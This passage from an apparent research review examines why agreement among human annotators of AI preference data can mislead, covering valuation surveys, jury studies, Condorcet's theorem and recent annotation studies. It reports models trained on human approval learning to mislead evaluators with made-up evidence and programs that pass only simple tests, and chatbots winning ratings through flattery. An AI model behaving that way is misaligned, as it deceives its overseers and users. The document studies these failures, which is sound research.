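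Carson and Hanemann reply that the survey described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so respondents who thought in percentages would have seen almost no difference. In a later version that compared 1% with 10%, people gave significantly higher values for the larger share. Carson and Hanemann add that most scope tests find some sensitivity, and that failures tend to have identifiable causes, such as asking for voluntary donations or describing a larger programme that respondents doubt will work. Theory also does not require the value to rise in proportion to the number of birds, because people may care less about each additional bird.

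That last point makes it hard to show conclusively that a survey has failed the test. Critics can call a small increase inadequate, while defenders can attribute it to satiation. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US government listed inadequate responsiveness to scope among the faults that would make a survey's findings "unreliable", using the word in its legal sense, which covers accuracy as well as consistency. Desvousges, Mathews and Train invoked this standard in 2012, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues disputed their analysis in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016).

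Peter Diamond, an economist who worked with Hausman, proposed a stricter check called the adding-up test. The value of one improvement, plus the value of a second to people who already have the first, should equal the value of both together. Carson and Hanemann object that researchers usually have to ask some respondents to pretend they have already received and paid for the first improvement, which they may not take seriously.

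Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, concluded that the method was "hopeless". He objected to hypothetical bias, scope problems, and the large gap between what people would pay to gain something and what they would accept to give it up. Until researchers solve these problems, he wrote, contingent valuation surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied that he had reviewed the literature selectively and that the debate was still open. The dispute is mostly about bias, so more evidence that answers are stable would do little to resolve it.

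### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Even when real money is at stake, the amounts people will pay can also be consistent across products without reflecting a settled value. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

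In another experiment, 132 people heard a sample of an unpleasant sound and then named the smallest payment they would accept to listen to it again. On average they asked for 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute, which is the rise with duration that a scope test checks for. But before the pricing began, the experimenters had asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. The first group then asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60 cents, and a gap remained after nine rounds of pricing.

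Ariely and colleagues then held auctions in groups of six to eight. Everyone in a group considered the same starting figure, either 10 cents or $1, and then wrote down bids, which the experimenter displayed on a board. Over the rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not converge. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. A measure of agreement within a single group would have improved as people settled on a price that the experimenters' starting figure had largely determined.

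Because the payments were real, the experiment also makes it harder to use cash as a criterion. But it does not show that people had no preferences at all. In a related experiment, the starting figure changed how much people asked to be paid to hear a sound, but had no detectable effect on how annoying they ranked the sound compared with events such as missing a bus.

### Shared outrage, erratic awards

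Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found a similar contrast between judgments and sums of money in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*. People considered cases in which an injured customer had sued a company. They largely agreed on how outrageous the company's behaviour was and how severely it should be punished, but their dollar awards were erratic.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, give the details of the same study, which Exxon funded. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten cases. One group rated outrage from 0 to 6, another rated the appropriate punishment from 0 to 6, and a third set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers then drew responses at random to form simulated juries and took the median response as each jury's verdict. The table shows how closely the verdicts of one set of juries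 matched those of another across 28 versions of the cases:

| Correlation between sets of juries | Outrage | Punishment | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people per jury | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 30 people per jury | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

For one case, the 95% range of simulated awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Sunstein (2024) explains in *The outrage heuristic* that the dollar scale has no upper limit and that the participants had no reference point for what a given sum meant. Two people who were equally outraged could therefore choose very different figures, and the low agreement on awards hid a view that people shared. Juries that used the 0-to-6 punishment scale predicted the whole sample's typical dollar awards better than juries that answered in dollars did, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.69.

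Whether the shared view was valid depends on its purpose. The punishment ratings are a good measure if punitive damages should express the community's outrage. But if damages should deter companies, economists would want larger awards when wrongdoing is harder to detect. In later experiments that Sunstein describes, changing the chance of detection made no difference to people's awards. Juries' ratings can therefore correlate at 0.89 and express outrage well, yet still be a poor guide to the awards needed for deterrence.

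Sunstein also reports a study in which about 3,000 people deliberated in real groups of six. In 27% of cases, the group's unanimous dollar verdict was at least as high as the highest figure that any member had chosen beforehand. In one group, the members' own figures ran from $200,000 to $10 million, and they agreed on $15 million. When annotation projects settle disagreements by discussion, as Lv and colleagues did to choose their "gold" labels, unanimity may likewise partly reflect the effect of the discussion.

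### What carries over to preference labels

Valuation researchers usually retest whether results are stable over time, while annotation projects usually measure agreement between different people. Suppose that 60% of households would vote for the river programme at a given price. A second survey would find about 60% again, but two households chosen at random would give the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An economist would call this a stable result from a divided public, while an annotation project would report agreement barely above chance and might discard the item.

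Contingent valuation's good record on retests therefore does not suggest that annotators should agree with one another. The closest equivalent for labels would be to show the same annotators the same pairs again later, or to check whether a new panel splits in the same proportions.

The size of hypothetical bias does not carry over to preference labels either, because contingent valuation estimates amounts, while most preference labels record only which of two responses is better. A person who doubled every value would still rank the options correctly. The order changes only when the exaggeration differs enough between options. For instance, people might say they would pay $30 for a cleaner river and $25 for a juicer, but actually pay $15 and $20. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that bias is larger for public goods such as the river, and somewhat stronger evidence that it is smaller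 when people choose between options than when they name a price. Both the A-or-B format and NVIDIA's six-step scale also avoid the unlimited range that made the dollar awards erratic.

The analogy does hold for errors that people share or repeat. In the auctions, all members of a group started from the same arbitrary figure, and their growing agreement did not reveal this. The high agreement on panel 1 likewise did not reveal that its raters were mostly rewarding polish. Economists could measure hypothetical bias only because some researchers had offered the same goods for real money. To measure bias in labels, a developer would need to compare them with some outcome other than the annotators' own choices.

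## High agreement produced by shared cues

A few research teams have compared people's judgments with something more reliable, such as a slower check for errors or the results of software tests. They found that people often make the same mistakes because the same features of a response mislead them. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when these shared mistakes are more common.

### Condorcet's argument

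The best argument for trusting agreement comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its two premises, competence and independence. Competence means that every juror has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. Independence means that learning whether one juror is right does not change the probability that another is. If both premises hold, larger juries are more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

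The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists, so it can apply to labels meant to show which of two responses has fewer errors, but not to labels that record personal taste.

Suppose three annotators each pick the more accurate response 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs and wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%, so they are unanimous on 37.0%. The unanimous verdict is right 0.343/0.370 = 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than a single annotator. If these assumptions hold, a developer has good reason to trust unanimous labels more than split ones.

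### What a shared error does to unanimity

Annotators usually work alone, but they can still make the same errors if they have the same evidence, training or distractions. *Jury Theorems* describes it as a tempting mistake to assume that people's errors are independent because they don't influence one another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors normally share evidence because they all hear the same witnesses. Annotators share the text of the two responses. If one response contains a mistake that looks convincing, it will probably convince more than one annotator.

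Now suppose that on 20% of pairs some cue, such as a confident tone, leads all three annotators to choose the worse response. On the other 80% they behave as before.

| | Independent errors | Shared cue on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.343 | 0.8 × 0.343 = 0.274 |
| All three wrong | 0.027 | 0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2 = 0.222 |
| Unanimous | 0.370 | 0.496 |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 0.343/0.370 = 93% | 0.274/0.496 = 55% |
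| Two-to-one majority is right | 70% | 70% |
| Two annotators agree | 58% | 66% |

The annotators are now unanimous on half the pairs, up from 37%, and kappa has risen from 0.16 to 0.33, but their unanimous verdicts are little better than chance. Split votes are now better evidence than unanimous ones, because the annotators never split on the pairs where the cue misleads them.

This fall is partly because each annotator is now right on only 56% of pairs. To isolate the effect of sharing errors, suppose each annotator is right on 87.5% of the pairs without the cue, and therefore on 70% of all pairs, as in Condorcet's case. The annotators are then unanimous on 74% of pairs, and their kappa is 0.65, above the 0.6 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats as acceptable. Yet their unanimous verdicts are right only 73% of the time, compared with 93% when errors were independent.

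A cue that always works is an extreme assumption. If it misled each annotator with a probability of 90% in the original example, unanimous verdicts would be right 62% of the time instead of 55%. A rarer cue also does less damage with three annotators, but it matters more as the panel grows:

| Annotators, all agreeing | No shared cue | Cue misleads all on 5% of pairs | Cue misleads all on 20% of pairs |
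|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% right | 77% right | 59% right |
| 3 | 93% | 81% | 55% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 35% | 10% |

Ten annotators who are each right 70% of the time will rarely all be right about the same pair. When all ten agree, it is more likely that a shared cue has misled them. Majority voting is more reliable than requiring unanimity. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on any pair without the cue, so its accuracy rises towards 80% in the last column. It can't go higher because the cue still misleads the majority on the remaining pairs, just as averaging could not correct the raters on panel 1 who all rewarded polish.

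Gunn and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern when they modelled police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. In earlier experiments, witnesses had picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimated that witnesses pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and after the first few, each additional witness lowered it. The researchers point out a similar effect in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, voted to convict.

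Applying Condorcet's argument separately to pairs with the cue and pairs without it makes the errors independent again within each group. But the competence premise fails on the pairs with the cue, because each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right about them. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension, because the information that makes independence plausible usually makes competence implausible.

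### Confident answers and missed errors

The 20% in the example is invented. But two experiments from 2023 and 2024, on models much weaker than today's, show that real annotators share errors of this kind.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, including false statements and refusals to answer. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Agreement on the error checks, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But AC1 tends to be high for rare labels, so 0.64 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Two people who each flagged a random 16% of texts would also reach about 0.64.

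In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. They also checked 300 of the responses carefully themselves, as an estimate of the true error rate. The table leaves out responses that refused the request:

| Style of response | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
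|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' labels ranked the three styles incorrectly by number of errors. Assertive responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Combining several people's labels for each response did not correct the ranking, as would be expected if most of those people had made the same mistake.

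Crowdworkers also rated more assertive responses higher for quality (correlation 0.68). This correlation is harder to interpret because good responses might simply sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues leave open which causes which. A response's overall impression can also affect how people judge its details. When the researchers swapped in a response to a different prompt, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, although a statement's truth does not depend on the prompt.

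These results are limited because the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the responses, and because the 300 responses were spread over five styles, so each percentage comes from about 60 texts at most. The effect also differed between features of style. Responses in complex language contained somewhat fewer errors than those in simple language, but crowdworkers counted nearly the same number in both.

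### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how closely people's judgments followed correctness, and what happened when they trained a model to win approval. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on preference labels. They used two tasks whose answers could be checked. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set averaging 34 tests.

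On the programs, the evaluators' judgments correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with correctness. If we treat 0.63 as the reliability of one judgment, noise alone would limit the correlation with correctness to √0.63, or 0.79, which is well above 0.49. Averaging the judgments of very many similar evaluators would raise the observed correlation only to about 0.49/0.79 = 0.62, because averaging does not remove the errors they share.

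The evaluators, computer science and electronics students, checked the programs in a similar way. They tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program and avoided complicated inputs, so most of them would miss the fault in a program that handles simple inputs correctly.

Wen and colleagues then trained the models on rewards that resembled human approval. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the answer key. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. In all three cases, people approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

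| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For the last two columns, Wen and colleagues counted only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so improved correctness can't explain why people approved more of them after training. The trained models produced more believable made-up evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

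With the reward in the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. When the error rate is above 50%, Condorcet's argument implies that a larger panel would be more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict, even if the evaluators made independent errors.

The evaluators had only three minutes for each question, with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) to consult, and ten minutes for each program. With more time they would probably have caught more mistakes. Only ten people judged the programs, and the models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. A stronger model might win approval by getting more answers right. But evaluators earned more for correct judgments and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their mistakes. Models that Wen and colleagues trained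 directly on correctness did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) suggests that people also take a similar shortcut when they check summaries. A summary counts as faithful only if its source supports every sentence, but annotators often seem to accept one if most sentences are sound. The researchers had five AI models judge individual sentences in four public datasets. In two datasets, annotators' overall labels followed the average of the sentence judgments more closely than they followed the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. The other two gave mixed results. The researchers then reviewed a sample of summaries that annotators had passed but in which all five models had rejected the same sentence. The models were right about 61 of the 78 sentences reviewed. Annotators who all took this shortcut would wrongly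 agree that a summary was faithful when its source supported most, but not all, of its sentences.

### Length, formatting and citations

Newer studies cover far more votes and more recent models, but most can only show which features tend to appear in winning responses. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning after controlling for other formatting and which model wrote the answer, and with 11% higher odds after also controlling for length and vocabulary. Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds per standard deviation, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds.

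These effects are small. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds means the one with more bold text wins 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. Two people judging the same pair would then agree 50.1% of the time, so nobody would notice the cue from their agreement rate. But the effect pushes many votes in the same direction. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking.

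The effect of citations seems to depend on who is judging. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, found that users preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages were irrelevant to the claims. The coefficient was 0.27 for irrelevant citations and 0.29 for supporting ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers voting on answers to scientific questions clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena.

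In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They found no significant effect of length after also controlling for citations and for how much content was unique to each answer. The researchers who compared the answers slightly preferred those that cited a wider range of sources, but also preferred fewer citations in total. They could open the cited papers, and their expertise probably helped them judge whether a citation was relevant. The difference from Search Arena is encouraging, but the two sites also had different questions and models, so expertise may not fully explain it.

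### Flattery and reputation

People also tend to give higher ratings to a chatbot that agrees with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering, agreeable responses about 9% higher than less agreeable ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

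In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement and left another with its normal behaviour. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9% of questions and the normal version on 59.6%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version of the model. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the normal version. Participants also rated the accuracy-first version less trustworthy and less respectful.

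These results do not establish that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions were matters of opinion and the accuracy figures came from a different set of questions. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. In a further study, participants used the chatbots' feedback to revise emails, and the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ between versions of the chatbot.

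More flattery does not always increase approval. Naveed and Fain's participants rated deliberately flattering versions no higher than the normal one. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to mildly supportive, then fell when the support became excessive. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, agreement increased trust when the chatbot's manner was neutral but reduced it when the chatbot also complimented them.

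Flattery differs from length or bold text because it mainly appeals to the person receiving it. Two users with opposite opinions may each reward a chatbot for taking their side. If they worked as annotators and judged the same conversation, a response that took one side would probably please only one of them. Their liking for flattery could then lower their agreement as annotators, even though it raises a flattering model's score when they are users.

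A model's reputation, by contrast, is the same for everyone who sees its name. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read an inflated, deflated or roughly accurate description of an AI model and then complete three tasks with it. Before starting the tasks, people who had read the inflated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. The gap narrowed as people used the model but did not close. People produced better work with better models, whichever description they had read. However, changes in their ratings tracked whether the model had met their expectations and were not significantly related to the quality of the work.

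This was a single session, and Morabito and colleagues graded the work mainly with an AI model. The AI model agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with one another, which was not very well. Still, annotators who all know that one response comes from a famous model could agree for that reason alone. Lv and colleagues avoided this by hiding the names of the models that wrote their research reports, although this works only if annotators don't recognise a model by its style.

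### When the cue is a real sign of quality

Annotators can have good reasons to favor these features, so not all of them should be called biases. A longer answer may be more complete, headings can make an answer easier to use, and people who know a subject often write about it with more confidence. Zilinskas and colleagues make this point about length, and they found no evidence that their adjusted rankings measured the models' abilities better than the raw ones.

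An annotator without time to check every claim may therefore be right to rely on a cue. Suppose that a cue settles 40% of pairs for all three annotators, and that they make independent judgments on the rest, where each is right 70% of the time. The value of a unanimous verdict then depends on how often the cue favours the better response:

| How often the cue favours the better response | Unanimous | Unanimous verdict is right |
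|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 62% of pairs | 91% |
| 50% of the time | 62% | 65% |
| 10% of the time | 62% | 40% |

The annotators are equally unanimous in all three cases, so researchers can't use agreement to tell a reliable cue from a misleading one. To find out whether the labels measure quality or only the cue, they have to check whether the cue still affects people's choices when quality stays the same.

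The studies differ in how well they separate the effect of a cue from the quality of the answer. Wen and colleagues come closest, because they compared approval of answers that were wrong both before and after training. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the assertive responses were less accurate than the hesitant ones, so accuracy cannot explain why crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The evidence on formatting is weaker, because Zilinskas and colleagues could adjust only for features they had measured, and an answer with more bold text may be better in other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the cue themselves,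 as *JudgmentBench* (2026) did by reversing which of two answers was longer.

A cue that is reliable when annotators make their choices can also become misleading later. Many programs that pass a few simple tests are correct, so the students' way of checking was reasonable for programs that had not been written to pass those tests. After Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing simple tests, it learned to write incorrect programs that passed them. The students kept using the same kind of test and approved 47.9% of the faulty programs, up from 29.6%.

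## Reliable panels that measure different things

A developer who suspects that annotators share a mistake could ask a second panel to label the same items. Public datasets rarely allow this comparison, because most use only one kind of annotator or merge all answers into one label. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) examined 13 datasets that researchers use to check AI judges, which are models that score other models' output. Only one allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels. Annotators within each panel agreed well, but the two panels' scores were almost unrelated.

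### Three experts and five crowdworkers

The dataset comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Sixteen computer systems each summarised the same 100 news articles, which gave 1,600 summaries. Five crowdworkers and three experts who had written about automatic summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Both panels had the same instructions.

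Narayanan had an AI model from 2024, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, score the same summaries. The table shows how its scores correlated with each panel's average, and how the people's scores correlated with one another:

| | AI judge and experts | AI judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
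| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer who had only the experts' scores would think the judge followed human opinion fairly well, while one who had only the crowdworkers' scores would think it was useless. The judge's limited ability doesn't explain the gap. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the largest model's did.

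The crowdworkers were not answering at random either, since each one's scores correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other four. Narayanan calculated that the system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% by chance. They seem to have reacted partly to something that all summaries of an article shared, such as its topic, but most of their agreement remains unexplained.

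Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores. In one example, a summary was factually accurate but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. If overall impressions fully explained the panels' disagreement, their overall scores should still have matched, but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between them.

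The panels also followed different procedures. In their first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.49). They then rechecked the scores they had disagreed on most, this time seeing one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. A developer who chose the panel with higher agreement would have picked the crowdworkers before this second round and the experts after it. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right, or that crowdworkers do poor work.

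Machine translation researchers had already found a similar split. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators and crowdworkers to rate ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh. The ten average scores from crowdworkers all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so chance may explain part of the difference.

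### What a correction for noise leaves out

Noise in either panel's ratings lowers the correlation between the panels, so researchers often correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result estimates the correlation between the panels' true scores. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' 0.83, so the correction raises the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.05. The crowdworkers' reliability would have to be about 0.002 for noise alone to explain why the correlation is 0.04 rather than 1.

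That calculation needs both panels, but a developer usually has only one and can calculate only the limit set by that panel's reliability, which *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calls a noise ceiling. For the crowdworkers' coherence scores, it is √0.83, or 0.91. A developer who compared the judge's 0.03 with this ceiling would conclude that the labels were sound and the judge was bad, and might then train a new judge to predict whatever the crowdworkers were responding to.

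The correction could fail to reveal even a clerical error. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the same article, the five scores for each summary would still match one another, so the reliability would still be 0.83. But the differences between systems would disappear, along with most of the correlation with the experts. Neither paper reports such an error. Narayanan checked the data partly by reproducing published agreement figures, but those would be the same with or without the error.

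### Three readings of "helpful"

Psychologists say that a measure has measurement invariance if it works in the same way for different groups. They usually test this with a model in which each score depends on the target:

score = intercept + loading × target + noise

The loading is how strongly the score responds to the target, and the intercept is the score to expect at an average level of the target. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last. Applied to groups of annotators, they look like this:

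| Level | What must be the same in each group | How annotators could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | What the scores measure | One group scores information and another scores comfort |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Both groups score accuracy, but one responds to it more strongly |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | One group gives higher scores to everything |

A difference in intercepts does not affect which of two responses annotators choose, because a lenient annotator is equally lenient to both. Narayanan mentions such a difference in DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Demographic groups differed in how readily they called something unsafe, but not in which items they objected to.

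Failure at the configural level is more serious, and the word "helpful" can cause it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed their driving test for the third time and asks for help. One reply explains the faults that examiners mark most often, another consoles them, and a third sets out a four-week practice plan. Three panels, each trained in a different reading of "helpful", could each agree unanimously on a different reply.

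A retest would not reveal the problem, because each annotator would interpret the criterion the same way again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they interpret it, or using statistical tests to find items on which groups respond differently. They also argue that a developer might tailor the model to each user if annotators want different things, but should rewrite the question if annotators have understood it differently. This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because an annotator who reads "helpful" as "consoling" may also believe that the person needs consolation.

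A broad question about helpfulness can miss differences between replies, as a study of emotional support shows. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist replies more often offered another way of seeing it. Ordinary raters found the two about equally helpful. When asked to look for endorsement, a majority of them noticed it in only 60% of the cases where both clinically trained raters had marked it.

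Ordinary raters may be the right panel for measuring how supported people feel, but their helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to whether a reply reinforces a one-sided account of a quarrel. Chi and colleagues did not track what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so we can't assume that the clinically trained raters' judgments serve users best.

### Training a panel to agree

Developers can raise agreement by choosing questions with answers that are easy to recognise. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts annotated 200 supportive conversations. They agreed closely on how much practical advice a reply gave (a median weighted kappa of 0.77), but much less on whether it conveyed an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings (0.29). A developer who kept revising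 the guidelines until annotators agreed could end up with labels that measure how much advice a reply gives, even if most users wanted to feel understood.

People with the same training can also agree because they share a taste. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to compare passages in the style of famous authors, one by an AI model and one by a writer with a graduate degree in creative writing. The readers were 28 people with the same kind of degree and 516 other college-educated people. When the models had only been given instructions and examples, the results for writing quality were:

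| | Creative-writing graduates | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI passage | about 27% of the time | about 57% of the time |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The general readers may be useful annotators despite their kappa of 0.08. If 0.08 is the reliability of one reader's choice, an average over 50 such readers would have a reliability of about 0.81. A literary magazine might still prefer the graduates' judgment, while a company making an app for casual readers would learn more from the general readers. The graduates' agreement may also partly reflect loyalty to a shared style, because they had written the human passages themselves, though nobody judged their own.

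The gap between the panels depends on the texts as well as the readers. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, the graduates 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. A developer who compared the panels only on these passages would have missed how sharply they could disagree.

### Datasets that reward opposite choices

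Developers often combine preference datasets from different groups of people, which can put conflicting labels into the same training run. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these conflicts without deciding beforehand what to look for. For each pair of responses, they turn both into lists of numbers that represent their content and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 recurring kinds of difference in a dataset, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model then describes each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each difference changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

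In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was associated with a win rate 14 percentage points lower. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower. These features came from separate analyses, so Movva and colleagues also had a language model check for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

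They then trained a reward model on the LMArena votes. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Noisy labels would have left the score near 25%, so this result suggests that the model learned from the votes to consistently prefer unsafe answers. Reversing the 1,000 labels in which a harmful answer had most clearly beaten a refusal raised the score to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other skills.

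The reversed labels record what LMArena's visitors preferred less accurately, but they are better for training a safe model because the visitors were answering a different question from the one the developer cared about. The benchmark is also a set of judgments about which answers are safe, so the gain shows that the new labels fit those judgments better.

These results are correlations, and the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, emphasising sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise responses for emphasising sustainability where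 it is relevant.

### When agreement is part of the target

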